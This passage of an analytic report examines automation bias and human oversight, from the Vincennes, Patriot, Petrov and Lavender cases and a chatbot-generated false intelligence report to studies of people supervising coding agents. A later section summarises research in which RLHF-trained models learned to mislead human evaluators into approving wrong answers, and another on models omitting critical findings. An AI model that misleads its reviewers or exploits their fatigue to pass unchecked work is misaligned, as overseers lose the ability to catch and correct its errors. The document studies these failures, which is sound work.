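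Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes shootdown as harm from a bias against automation, and conclude that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it. Their evidence that the crew had this training is weak, because the manual they quote dates from three years after the shootdown. The Navy may have added the manual's warnings in response to it.

It is also unclear whether the crew distrusted AEGIS. They seem to have misread what it showed them rather than read it correctly and rejected it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge in a note that Navy research pointed to other causes, including the design of the AEGIS display and the crew's tendency to see what they expected. *Machine Failing* traces the problem further back, to how the military buys software. Contractors do much of the development, and the sailors and soldiers who will use the software have little say. Ding applies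 the same explanation to the Patriot shootdowns.

Whichever cause mattered most, the crew of the Vincennes made an error that AEGIS had not made, and the residual error rate does not count errors of this kind. They might have caught the mistake if AEGIS had wrongly labelled the airliner a fighter, but we can't tell from one case how often they would have.

It is hard to isolate the effect of an organisation's trust in its machines by comparing Patriot with AEGIS, even though the machines were similar and the organisations trusted them to different degrees. The accidents happened 15 years apart, one on a ship in the middle of a battle and the others on land. A fair comparison would need the number of tracks that each service's crews assessed and how many they got wrong.

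### What a collection of accidents can show

People write reports about accidents, not about the times an operator rechecked a track and held fire, so a collection of accidents can't show how often operators check well. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* has this limitation, and so does *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems. The latter examines the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns and the destruction of two more airliners, in 2014 and 2020.

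The cases also leave out the times when trusting the machine was right. Patriot crews who trusted their software helped to stop nine ballistic missiles in 2003, and a more sceptical crew might have hesitated too long over one of them. Kahn and colleagues point out that automation has made flying safer overall. Judging whether operators trust a machine too much means comparing the harm from following it when it is wrong with the harm from ignoring it when it is right, and the cases mostly cover the first kind of harm.

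Hindsight makes the errors look more avoidable than they were. An investigator who knows that the track was a Tornado can pick out the clues that pointed that way, but the crew had to weigh those clues against others that pointed to an incoming missile. That makes it hard to say whether the crew had contrary evidence available.

Most of the systems were not modern AI either. Patriot and AEGIS classified tracks by criteria that engineers and sailors had set, and the Post Office system was accounting software. Tesla's software comes closest to today's systems. A crew could in principle have learned the criteria that led Patriot to misclassify a descending jet as a missile. Nobody can give an analyst a similar list for a large language model, so she may find its errors harder to anticipate than Patriot's.

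None of the people in the CSET cases was an intelligence analyst. The Patriot operators come closest, since they had to identify a radar track from incomplete evidence and a machine's label. But they had a minute at most and believed a missile was heading for them. An analyst preparing a report on a naval base can usually wait for another photograph or ask a colleague. Time and safety should help her check more carefully, but not if nobody has told her where the software tends to fail.

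Despite these limits, a few accidents are enough to show that a human in the loop does not guarantee safety. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado decided to fire based on the system's wrong identification, and the second look did not save the F/A-18. The accidents also show which parts of a human check can fail together. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they had little independent information, perhaps too little time, and no training in recognising false alarms.

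### More human control, or better human control

Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent all accidents or errors. They don't propose removing people, and think that properly calibrating the technical and human safeguards offers the best chance of managing the risks. They recommend qualification standards so that users understand what a system can and can't do. They also want developers to keep designs consistent across upgrades and explain any departure to existing users, and organisations to review their policies regularly as the technology changes. These proposals are sensible and follow from the cases, but the cases don't show how much any of them would reduce errors.

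The Defense Science Board went further and called for more operator involvement and control in Patriot. The Army tried this in a 2006 test with new software and a Fire Coordination Center, a command post similar in concept to the combat information centres on Navy AEGIS cruisers. Friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent in the test, according to Hawley, who had warned beforehand that the unit's training was going badly.

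In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), Hawley, Mares and Giammanco held that a decision to fire counts as human control only if it comes from conscious problem solving, so pressing the button on the system's recommendation is not enough. Hawley wrote in 2017 that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He added that he was no longer sure what adequate training would be, and that it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still thought automatic defences were necessary against large missile attacks, but wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust them.

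## Reported cases from intelligence and warning work

Outsiders know how analysts use automated systems mostly from incidents that journalists or retired officers have disclosed. Four of these incidents bear on oversight: a false report about a Chinese ship, a strike on an Iranian school, Israel's Lavender system and a Soviet missile alarm in 1983. In the Soviet case, an officer distrusted the alarm. In the other three, it is hard to show that automation bias caused the error, because haste, orders or bad data could also explain it.

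### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the claim with a chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

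The analyst worked at a special operations command and entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, which retells the CNN story. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

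Report (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency, repeats CNN's breakdown of what each source said. Four people said that the military planned to intercept the ship. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two, along with another person, said that planes were already in the air. Ynet attributes the claims about the boarding party and the planes to all four. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* calls the components nuclear arms. All these articles are based on the one CNN story, so they don't independently confirm it.

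No official has confirmed the story publicly. The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific did not respond to CNN, and NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* adds that Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. A former senior official told CNN that the two are not necessarily very different.

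Whether the analyst showed automation bias depends on the manifest's wording. If it named an ordinary material in plain words, and the analyst never reread it after getting the chatbot's answer, this was the weak form of automation bias. If it gave only a trade name or a code that the analyst could not interpret, there may have been no contrary evidence available, and the mistake was to rely on an answer the analyst could not check. The published accounts don't settle this, so the analyst's deference to the chatbot is only a reasonable guess.

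Unlike the analyst, the officers who received the report apparently did not know that a chatbot had supplied its central claim, since officials discovered the AI's part only when they looked into the report. Without knowing that a machine was involved, the officers could not have trusted it too much. They trusted an analyst and a familiar format, and the second use of AI made that easier by making a bad answer look professional. A label like NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" might have prompted someone to ask questions earlier, though an analyst who had edited the text might not have thought it needed one.

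Officials caught the error shortly before the planned operation, when they dug deeper into the report. The accounts don't include their reason for doing so. If the military always re-examines the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, it would probably catch the next mistake of this kind too, but it might not if the check depended on one officer happening to be suspicious. Either way, the prospect of a clash with China gave people a strong reason to look again. A false report about a cargo of fertiliser would not have led the military to launch planes, and it might still be recorded in a database as fact.

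Analysts made similar mistakes before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and an inspection in a Saudi port found none. So the 2026 case doesn't show that AI makes such errors more common. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* quotes a narrower complaint from one of CNN's sources, that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

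The story is also weak evidence of how often this happens. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) reports that, according to CNN's sources, such hallucinations (false statements that an AI presents as fact) were not isolated in the intelligence community. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and entered tens of millions of prompts within five months. If one in every million of 30 million prompts led to a seriously misleading report, there would be 30 such reports. The public would have heard about at most one of them, since the analyst in this case may not have used that platform.

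### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The target data was out of date. An analyst had reportedly recorded a correction, but in a tool that was not connected to the rest of the targeting process. Attention then turned to the Maven Smart System, the US military's software for combining intelligence from many sources and working through possible targets.

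This was a database failure if the person who approved the target saw only the old entry and couldn't see the note in an unconnected tool. It was automation bias if the reviewer also had a recent image showing a school but approved the strike because the software listed the site as a valid target. A reviewer who could have called up such an image but didn't would have shown the weak form of automation bias. The reported facts fit a database failure better, but they don't rule out either form of bias, because they concern the data and include little about what the reviewer looked at.

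The residual error rate is calculated as if an error disappears once somebody catches it. If the report of the correction is right, somebody caught the error in the Minab case and the strike still went ahead. A more useful figure is the catch rate multiplied by the share of corrections that reach the person who decides. If analysts catch 80% of errors but only half of their corrections reach that person, the effective catch rate is 40%, and asking the analysts to be more careful would do little to raise it.

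A close precedent predates modern AI. In May 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA picked the wrong building. The databases that should have exposed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the strike went ahead.

Software could make such failures more or less likely. A system that gathers everything on one screen can show a correction to everyone at once, but it can also make an old entry look as current as a new one. Someone whose screen looks complete has less reason to telephone the analyst who knows the site. The military reportedly changed Maven after the strike. Making corrections visible would address the database failure, but it would not show whether reviewers had been examining the targets.

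### Lavender

The best-known account of Lavender is an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the software rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

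According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the identifications by hand about two weeks into the war and found that roughly 90% were correct. It then let units use the lists without examining the raw data behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

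A check of that kind can catch one sort of error, a woman on a list of men. The officers described other errors that take much longer than 20 seconds to find, such as listing a militant's relative or a civilian who had been given a phone that a militant once used. If the army's sample was accurate and the check caught few of these mistakes, the error rate after the check was close to the machine's 10%.

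Lack of time doesn't fully explain why the checks were so short. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in 16 eight-hour shifts. A slower check was conceivable, although the army may not have had 50 suitable analysts free and the list kept changing.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that it does not use AI to identify militants, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, since officers can skip an examination that their directives require. The officers' account is more believable because it is unflattering to them, but officers who speak to a magazine critical of the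 war are unlikely to be typical. The military faces accusations of war crimes, which gives it a strong reason to describe its procedures favourably. Nobody has published the records that could settle the dispute.

Even if the officers' accounts are accurate, they mostly describe a policy. The army had an estimate of the error rate, accepted it and told people to proceed. One officer also showed some sign of personal trust, saying he had more faith in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He may have been right, and without the error rate of angry, exhausted human analysts, nobody can say whether he trusted the machine too much. In the Israeli experiment described earlier, military personnel were more reluctant to strike on an AI's information than on an officer's, which also counts against the idea that soldiers defer to AI by instinct. But the participants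 were not under orders to accept the AI's targets.

If the officers' account is true, Lavender is the clearest reported case of an organisation removing a human check because a machine had tested well. But 90% accuracy is an odd reason to remove the check, since it means one name in ten is wrong.

### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow that received signals from Soviet satellites watching American missile fields. The computers reported a missile launch and then four more, and rated the alarm as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm.

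The account comes mainly from Petrov and his former commander, General Yuri Votintsev, who made it public in the 1990s. Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. He had learned that an American attack would be massive, so opening with five missiles made no sense to him. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing. He also thought his civilian education helped, and that colleagues with purely military training would have reported an attack. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure, and put the odds at about even.

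The system's newness can explain only part of his doubt, although people sometimes cite the case as proof that operators distrust new machines and would have obeyed an older one. Suppose that on any given night the chance of an American attack is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm from an unproven system is 1 in 1,000. An alarm then means a real attack about 1% of the time. If engineers make false alarms a hundred times rarer, the figure rises to 50%, and an officer who still dismissed every alarm would be reckless. But if a report of only five missiles is ten times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, the chance of a real attack falls back to about 9%, even with the better system.

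The numbers are invented, but they separate what Petrov knew about the machine from what he knew about war. His distrust of the new system would have faded, rightly, as the system built up a good record. His knowledge of what a real attack should look like would have mattered more with a better system, because the remaining false alarms would have been harder to dismiss for any other reason. He was also luckier than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, because he had a second set of sensors to wait for.

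In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations disputed the popular account that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. It said that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a launch would have required confirmation from several systems. That seems plausible, though Soviet leaders expected an American attack in 1983 and might not have judged the evidence calmly. The incident shows a reviewer catching a machine's error while thinking he might be wrong, but it is unknown how many other duty officers would have done the same.

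### Machines that write the report

Petrov had to judge a machine's alarm, whereas American agencies now also have AI write the documents that reviewers read. UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) says that on 9 April 2026 the CIA announced its first report written entirely by a machine, which came from one of more than 300 AI projects the agency ran in 2025. In *AI+Intelligence Summit*, SCSP, the think tank that hosted deputy director Michael Ellis's speech, calls the same document the CIA's first "AI-assisted" intelligence report. The difference matters for oversight, because "AI-assisted" could describe anything from corrected punctuation to the false report on the Chinese ship. The Cipher Brief says that some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

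The armed forces are adopting AI at least as fast. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to remove barriers to AI and make it available to about 3 million military and civilian personnel, according to Ynet. ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* reports that in June the White House directed the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI. Rules for checking its output have not kept up. Officials told CNN that there is no single standard for checking AI output and that different parts of the government use different systems under different rules, according to Hindustan Times. One source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or friendly fire.

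Daniel Suitor, a former targeting analyst who now works for the AI company Legion Intelligence, says that when an analyst uses an AI system to summarize part of a report, the analyst knows what was left out but the supervisor who reviews the summary does not. He wants each intelligence product to include a record of its sources, its assumptions, and which of the AI's proposals the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells AI systems to intelligence agencies, so he has a financial interest in the proposal, but the problem is real. With such a record, a reader of the ship report would have seen at once that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot.

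### What intelligence officers write

Intelligence officers have begun to debate this in *Studies in Intelligence* (2026), the CIA's professional journal. In the June 2026 issue, an associate professor at the National Intelligence University, which educates intelligence officers, argues that earlier technology changed the inputs to analysis, for example by providing more images and faster processing, while people still did the reasoning. Generative AI can suggest the hypotheses and frame the question, so it influences an analyst before there is any conclusion to check.

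Automation bias can also extend to how a question is framed. If an AI system frames the question as "What weapons material is the ship carrying?", an analyst may check every item in the answer and catch wrong details without ever asking whether the ship is carrying any weapons material.

The article also argues that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because they sound authoritative, and may accept them uncritically when short of time. Junior analysts may also have fewer of the exchanges with mentors through which they learn to judge evidence, which extends Bainbridge's worry about lost practice to people who never had the practice. The article offers no measurements for these points, only arguments from other research. One of its arguments for the claim that AI cannot think is weak because it relies on a language model's own explanation, when asked, that it can't generate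 new knowledge.

It ends with five recommendations:

- Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
- Agencies should emphasise or require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis.
- Analysts should use several AI models together with human judgment, so that they don't all arrive at the same answer.
- Agencies should train analysts in AI's limits, including hallucination and overconfidence.
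- Agencies should keep audit logs and review cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

The first would have helped most with the Chinese ship, where the readers did not know that AI was involved. Using several models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Three models that read the same misleading manifest could agree on the wrong cargo, which would make the analyst more confident. The case for training is weaker than it looks, since knowledge of AI made no detectable difference to whether West Point cadets and civilians followed wrong advice. Reviewing mistakes after the event is sensible, but it covers only the errors that somebody noticed. To learn what share of errors gets caught, an agency would also have to audit products that nobody has complained about.

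In *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the same journal, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that systems that reward speed and easily readable products gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject deeply or to withhold a judgment they can't support. He adds that these pressures rarely cause immediate errors. If so, an agency could go years without an incident while its analysts became worse at preventing one. His claim is plausible and matches the complacency described in the laboratory studies, but it is hard to disprove because a clean record is equally consistent with the opposite claim.

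If intelligence is delegation, as Martin describes it, a commander who reads a report cannot be expected to repeat the analysis and can only judge whether the people who did it deserve his trust. AI makes this harder if he doesn't know how much of the work the analyst did.

Another contributor to the journal, the former senior CIA analyst Schlickenmaier, worries more about moving too slowly. *Software-Defined Intelligence* argues that without radical change the intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete before they know it. An agency that rereads everything its software produces will deliver some warnings late, and a late warning can do as much harm as a false one. Outsiders are even less likely to learn of these delays than of mistaken reports, because people don't leak stories about accurate summaries that analysts spent too long checking.

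### Secrecy and leaks

The public hears mainly about errors that got through the ordinary checks and then caused, or nearly caused, something dramatic, because errors that nobody notices can't leak and errors that an analyst quietly corrects aren't news. Suppose that one agency's software makes 1,000 serious errors a year and analysts catch 990 of them, while another's makes 20 and analysts catch 10. Ten errors get through at each agency. If one in ten of them leaks, newspapers will report one scandal at each, although the first agency's analysts catch 99% of the errors and the second's catch half.

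The people who disclosed these cases also chose what to disclose. CNN's sources and the Lavender officers seem to have been alarmed by what they saw, and colleagues who saw careful checking had less reason to call a journalist. Official announcements tend to favor successes. Ellis announced the CIA's first machine-written report, but the accounts of his speech don't include how many mistakes the report contained or whether anyone looked for them.

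Disclosure can also be slow. Petrov's story stayed secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed, and by then it depended largely on the memories of two men. The ship story came out after a few months, but without the chatbot's answer, the manifest or the name of the cargo. The public issues of *Studies in Intelligence* consist of unclassified extracts, so the most specific discussion of particular failures may be in articles outsiders cannot read.

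If an agency has measured how often its analysts catch a machine's errors, it has good reason to keep the figure secret, because an opponent could use it to estimate how likely a planted falsehood is to get through.

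## Studies of people checking today's AI systems

Intelligence agencies may keep their catch rates secret, but companies that sell AI have begun to publish some similar figures. Most recent evidence is about programmers supervising *coding agents*, AI systems that write and change software in many steps and run commands on the user's computer. Programming suits this research because an experimenter can plant a fault in a program and know whether the reviewer found it. Programmers aren't intelligence analysts, but they face the same choice between reading a machine's work closely and approving it because it looks right.

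### Approving an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve each command and file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't paying attention, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too.

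Anthropic has also measured a catch rate with *seeded errors*, known mistakes planted among real outputs. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the study changed the text of one approval request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The automated classifier Anthropic built to replace these requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

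The testers did far worse than the students in Skitka's simulated cockpit, who caught 47% of their aid's errors. One reason may be that the testers had nothing to lose, since their environment existed only for the study. A developer whose own files are at risk would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result to justify making its classifier the default, which gave it a reason to prefer a test on which people do badly. Still, people who know they are being evaluated should be more careful than usual, and a clearly dangerous command should be easy to spot.

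The catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may reflect growing complacency, but the testers who met the dangerous command late may instead have been careless from the start, because people who click through requests without reading them reach their fiftieth sooner. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the command's position in the session at random.

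The testers would also have added little as a second check behind the classifier. They rejected only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

People don't approve everything this readily. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan is short and concerns what the user wants, which she knows better than the machine does, while an individual command often looks like a technical detail. An analyst might likewise send back a summary that answers the wrong question, but accept one that answers the right question without opening the reports it cites.

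Another Anthropic study, from February 2026, compared new and experienced users. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

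That is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't show what share of the agent's errors users catch. Experienced users may set harder tasks, on which the agent makes more mistakes. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 10% of a beginner's turns and 30% of an expert's. The beginner, who interrupts 5% of turns, could be stopping up to half of the errors, while the expert, who interrupts 9%, could be stopping at most 30%. Anthropic also acknowledges that its default settings explain part of the rise in automatic approval, since everyone starts with approval requests switched on and has to learn how to turn them off.

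### Faults that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* comes closer to measuring what supervisors of an agent miss. Its researchers gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six small tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it had a fault that made the supplied checks fail. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, which broke one of the task's requirements even though the checks passed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

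Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. About a fifth of all finished programs therefore still contained a silent defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, participants rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Laziness doesn't explain most of the misses. The researchers traced how far participants got on each of the 71 tasks.

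| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked anything beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Checked a risk that followed from the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The biggest loss came among people who checked only in a general way, by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

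In about half of the tasks, contrary evidence was available only to someone who thought of the right test. Missing that evidence resembles the weak form of automation bias, but it is at least partly a lack of insight. In five tasks, participants had the evidence in front of them but did not understand what it meant. Telling participants to be vigilant would have helped few of them, because in 65 of 71 cases they had already done more than the rules required.

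More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often handed multi-step work to AI did no better than those who rarely did. Skill also mattered in the experiment with West Point cadets, where being able to recognise aircraft without help mattered at least as much as resisting bad advice.

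After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had performed. In the second round, the catch rate rose from 28% to 51%. They ran extra checks about as often as before, but aimed more of them at the right thing. That is encouraging, but one participant said the first results had made him suspect a trap in the questions, and few analysts learn within the hour which of their judgments were wrong.

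Seeing an obvious fault also seemed to sharpen people's attention for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this suggestive. However, participants who got the silent defect before the obvious fault fixed 39%, and if the effect had simply worn off, the rate should have fallen only to about that level. The group with the gap had only six people, so chance or harder tasks probably account for part of the result.

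The agent in this experiment was wrong in two out of three tasks, more than users would likely accept in a real product. The experiment therefore measured how often people miss errors when errors are common. The prevalence effect suggests that they would miss a larger share if only one task in a hundred contained an error.

### More code for each reviewer

Outside the laboratory, AI has given reviewers more work to check. Software teams usually divide their work into *pull requests*, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before someone merges them into the shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Monthly pull requests per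 active developer rose from 21 to 44, and by the end of the study the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
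| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. So reviewers did about as much careful review as before, but the company tripled the amount of code. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that went through without a written human comment quadrupled.

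Reviewers do not seem to have approved code with less scrutiny because a machine wrote it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, possibly because people give agents narrower tasks, but that pull requests from four of the five agents draw more comments.

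Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. From early 2024 to mid-2026, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line of code fell to 36% of its starting level for pull requests with signs of AI use and to 46% for the others. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the two suggests that each contributor's code received about as many comments in total as before.

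Comments fell on code without signs of AI use, which might suggest that reviewers were overworked, whoever wrote the code. But some of that code probably came from AI too, because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests, which they treat as a minimum. A line of AI-written code may also need less comment than a line that a person wrote in 2024, and their count of comments can't separate this lower need from inattention.

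Review can weaken even when nobody trusts the machine more than it deserves, which is a different problem from those the older experiments studied. If an AI system produces three times as much work and the reviewers' hours stay the same, they will read a smaller share of it. An intelligence agency whose software writes three times as many draft reports would face the same problem, even if its analysts stayed as sceptical as before.

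### What a flat revert rate can hide

Less review did no obvious damage at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo merged changes that cause trouble, declined slightly. The share that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, so the extra work mostly reached the product. In the weeks after merging their AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

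One explanation is that the review was sound, perhaps because the automated reviewers caught faults in code that people no longer read. Another is that AI-written code had fewer faults to begin with. The third is that more faults got through and nobody noticed them. A revert requires someone to notice a fault, and people are less likely to notice faults in code they have never read. The next table uses invented numbers to show how the same revert rate can occur in very different situations.

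| | Changes with a fault | Faults caught in review | Changes with an uncaught fault | Uncaught faults that someone later notices and reverts | Revert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8% | 50% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Better code, weaker review | 5% | 20% | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Slightly worse code, weaker review, fewer faults noticed | 10% | 20% | 8% | 25% | 2% |

In the last row, twice as many changes contain an uncaught fault as before, and the revert rate is the same.

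He and colleagues found one hint of hidden problems. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, more than new features (2.1 times) or pull requests in general (1.8 times). Developers may be repairing faults in AI-written code instead of reverting it, especially now that AI makes repairs easier. They may also just be working through old bugs. The researchers can't tell, because they had no records of which faults the fixes addressed.

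They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but that they can't rule out slower damage, because reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. That seems right. Code that crashes the product gets reverted within days, so a flat rate of reverts and quick fixes is decent evidence that such failures did not become more common. It is weak evidence about less visible faults, such as a program that doesn't subtract refunds. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people miss that kind of fault, because the tests pass and the program runs.

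Intelligence agencies should be even more cautious about treating a low correction rate as success. Software companies learn about many of the faults in their products from customers, but an agency that counts how many reports it later withdraws may learn about few of its errors.

### Systems trained to win approval

In all these studies, the machine's errors did not depend on what the reviewer would notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, can change that. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how this training affects the people who evaluate the model's answers.

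After the training, evaluators approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were not necessarily more correct. In a question-answering task, the share of answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 43% to 58% with one reward system and from 41% to 48% with another. In a programming task, it rose from 31% to 46%. Most of the new mistakes were wrong answers that evaluators accepted, and in the question-answering task they accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence.

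A rate of 58% is worse than chance, which means the evaluators were relying on misleading signs of quality.

This is the worst case for the question of whether better machines make people worse at checking them. The model became more persuasive while its accuracy hardly changed, so any rise in the reviewers' miss rate meant more uncaught errors.

The experiment is two years old, so its exact figures are weak evidence about today's models. The direction of the effect probably still matters, because the mechanism requires only that reviewers mistakenly reward some errors. The researchers also found that a model trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often, but a developer who could always tell right answers from wrong ones would have less need for reviewers.

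Reviewers can also miss what a system leaves out, even if it wasn't trained to please them. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 short radiology cases, each with a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding, such as a collapsed lung. When he asked four AI models to report all significant findings, they almost always mentioned the dangerous one. When he asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, two of the models mentioned the dangerous finding in 8% and 9% of cases, and the other two in 48% and 53%.

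Shin generated the cases from templates, and other AI models judged the answers. He also found a weaker effect in driving scenes with more obvious hazards, so the size of the gap in real use is uncertain. People also miss things they aren't looking for. In an experiment he cites, 83% of radiologists looking for lung nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to the scan. But a radiologist who asks an AI system about a nodule and reads only its answer can't find a problem the answer leaves out, however carefully she reads. An analyst who asks only about a ship's missiles may likewise get an accurate answer and never learn that the ship is sinking.

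Researchers hope that AI can help people review work they could not assess on their own. One model might criticise another's answer, for example, or two models might argue opposite sides before a human judge. Bodkin and colleagues write that such methods have shown progress in limited settings, but that they know of no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. Automated reviewers like those at He and colleagues' company are already widely used, but researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

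### Does overseeing agents wear people out?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which connects many of these findings. The user of an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging whether each step is safe and correct, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. She starts using shortcuts, such as treating fluent text or a passed test as a sign that the work is right, and she loses practice, as Bainbridge's operators did. Developers may then count her quick approvals as successes and train the next system on them, so it produces more of what tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

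The data support the claim about shortcuts well. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and many participants in *Looks Fine to Me* treated general tests as sufficient.

The claim that people lose their skills has much weaker support. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Those experiments tested people who were still acquiring a skill, so they don't show that experts lose theirs. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of models' work, and that he barely looks at raw code any more. He is well placed to know, but he is one person. If frequent use of agents quickly eroded people's judgment, the heavy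 users in *Looks Fine to Me* should have caught fewer defects than the others. The researchers found no such difference, though with 36 participants they could have missed a moderate one.

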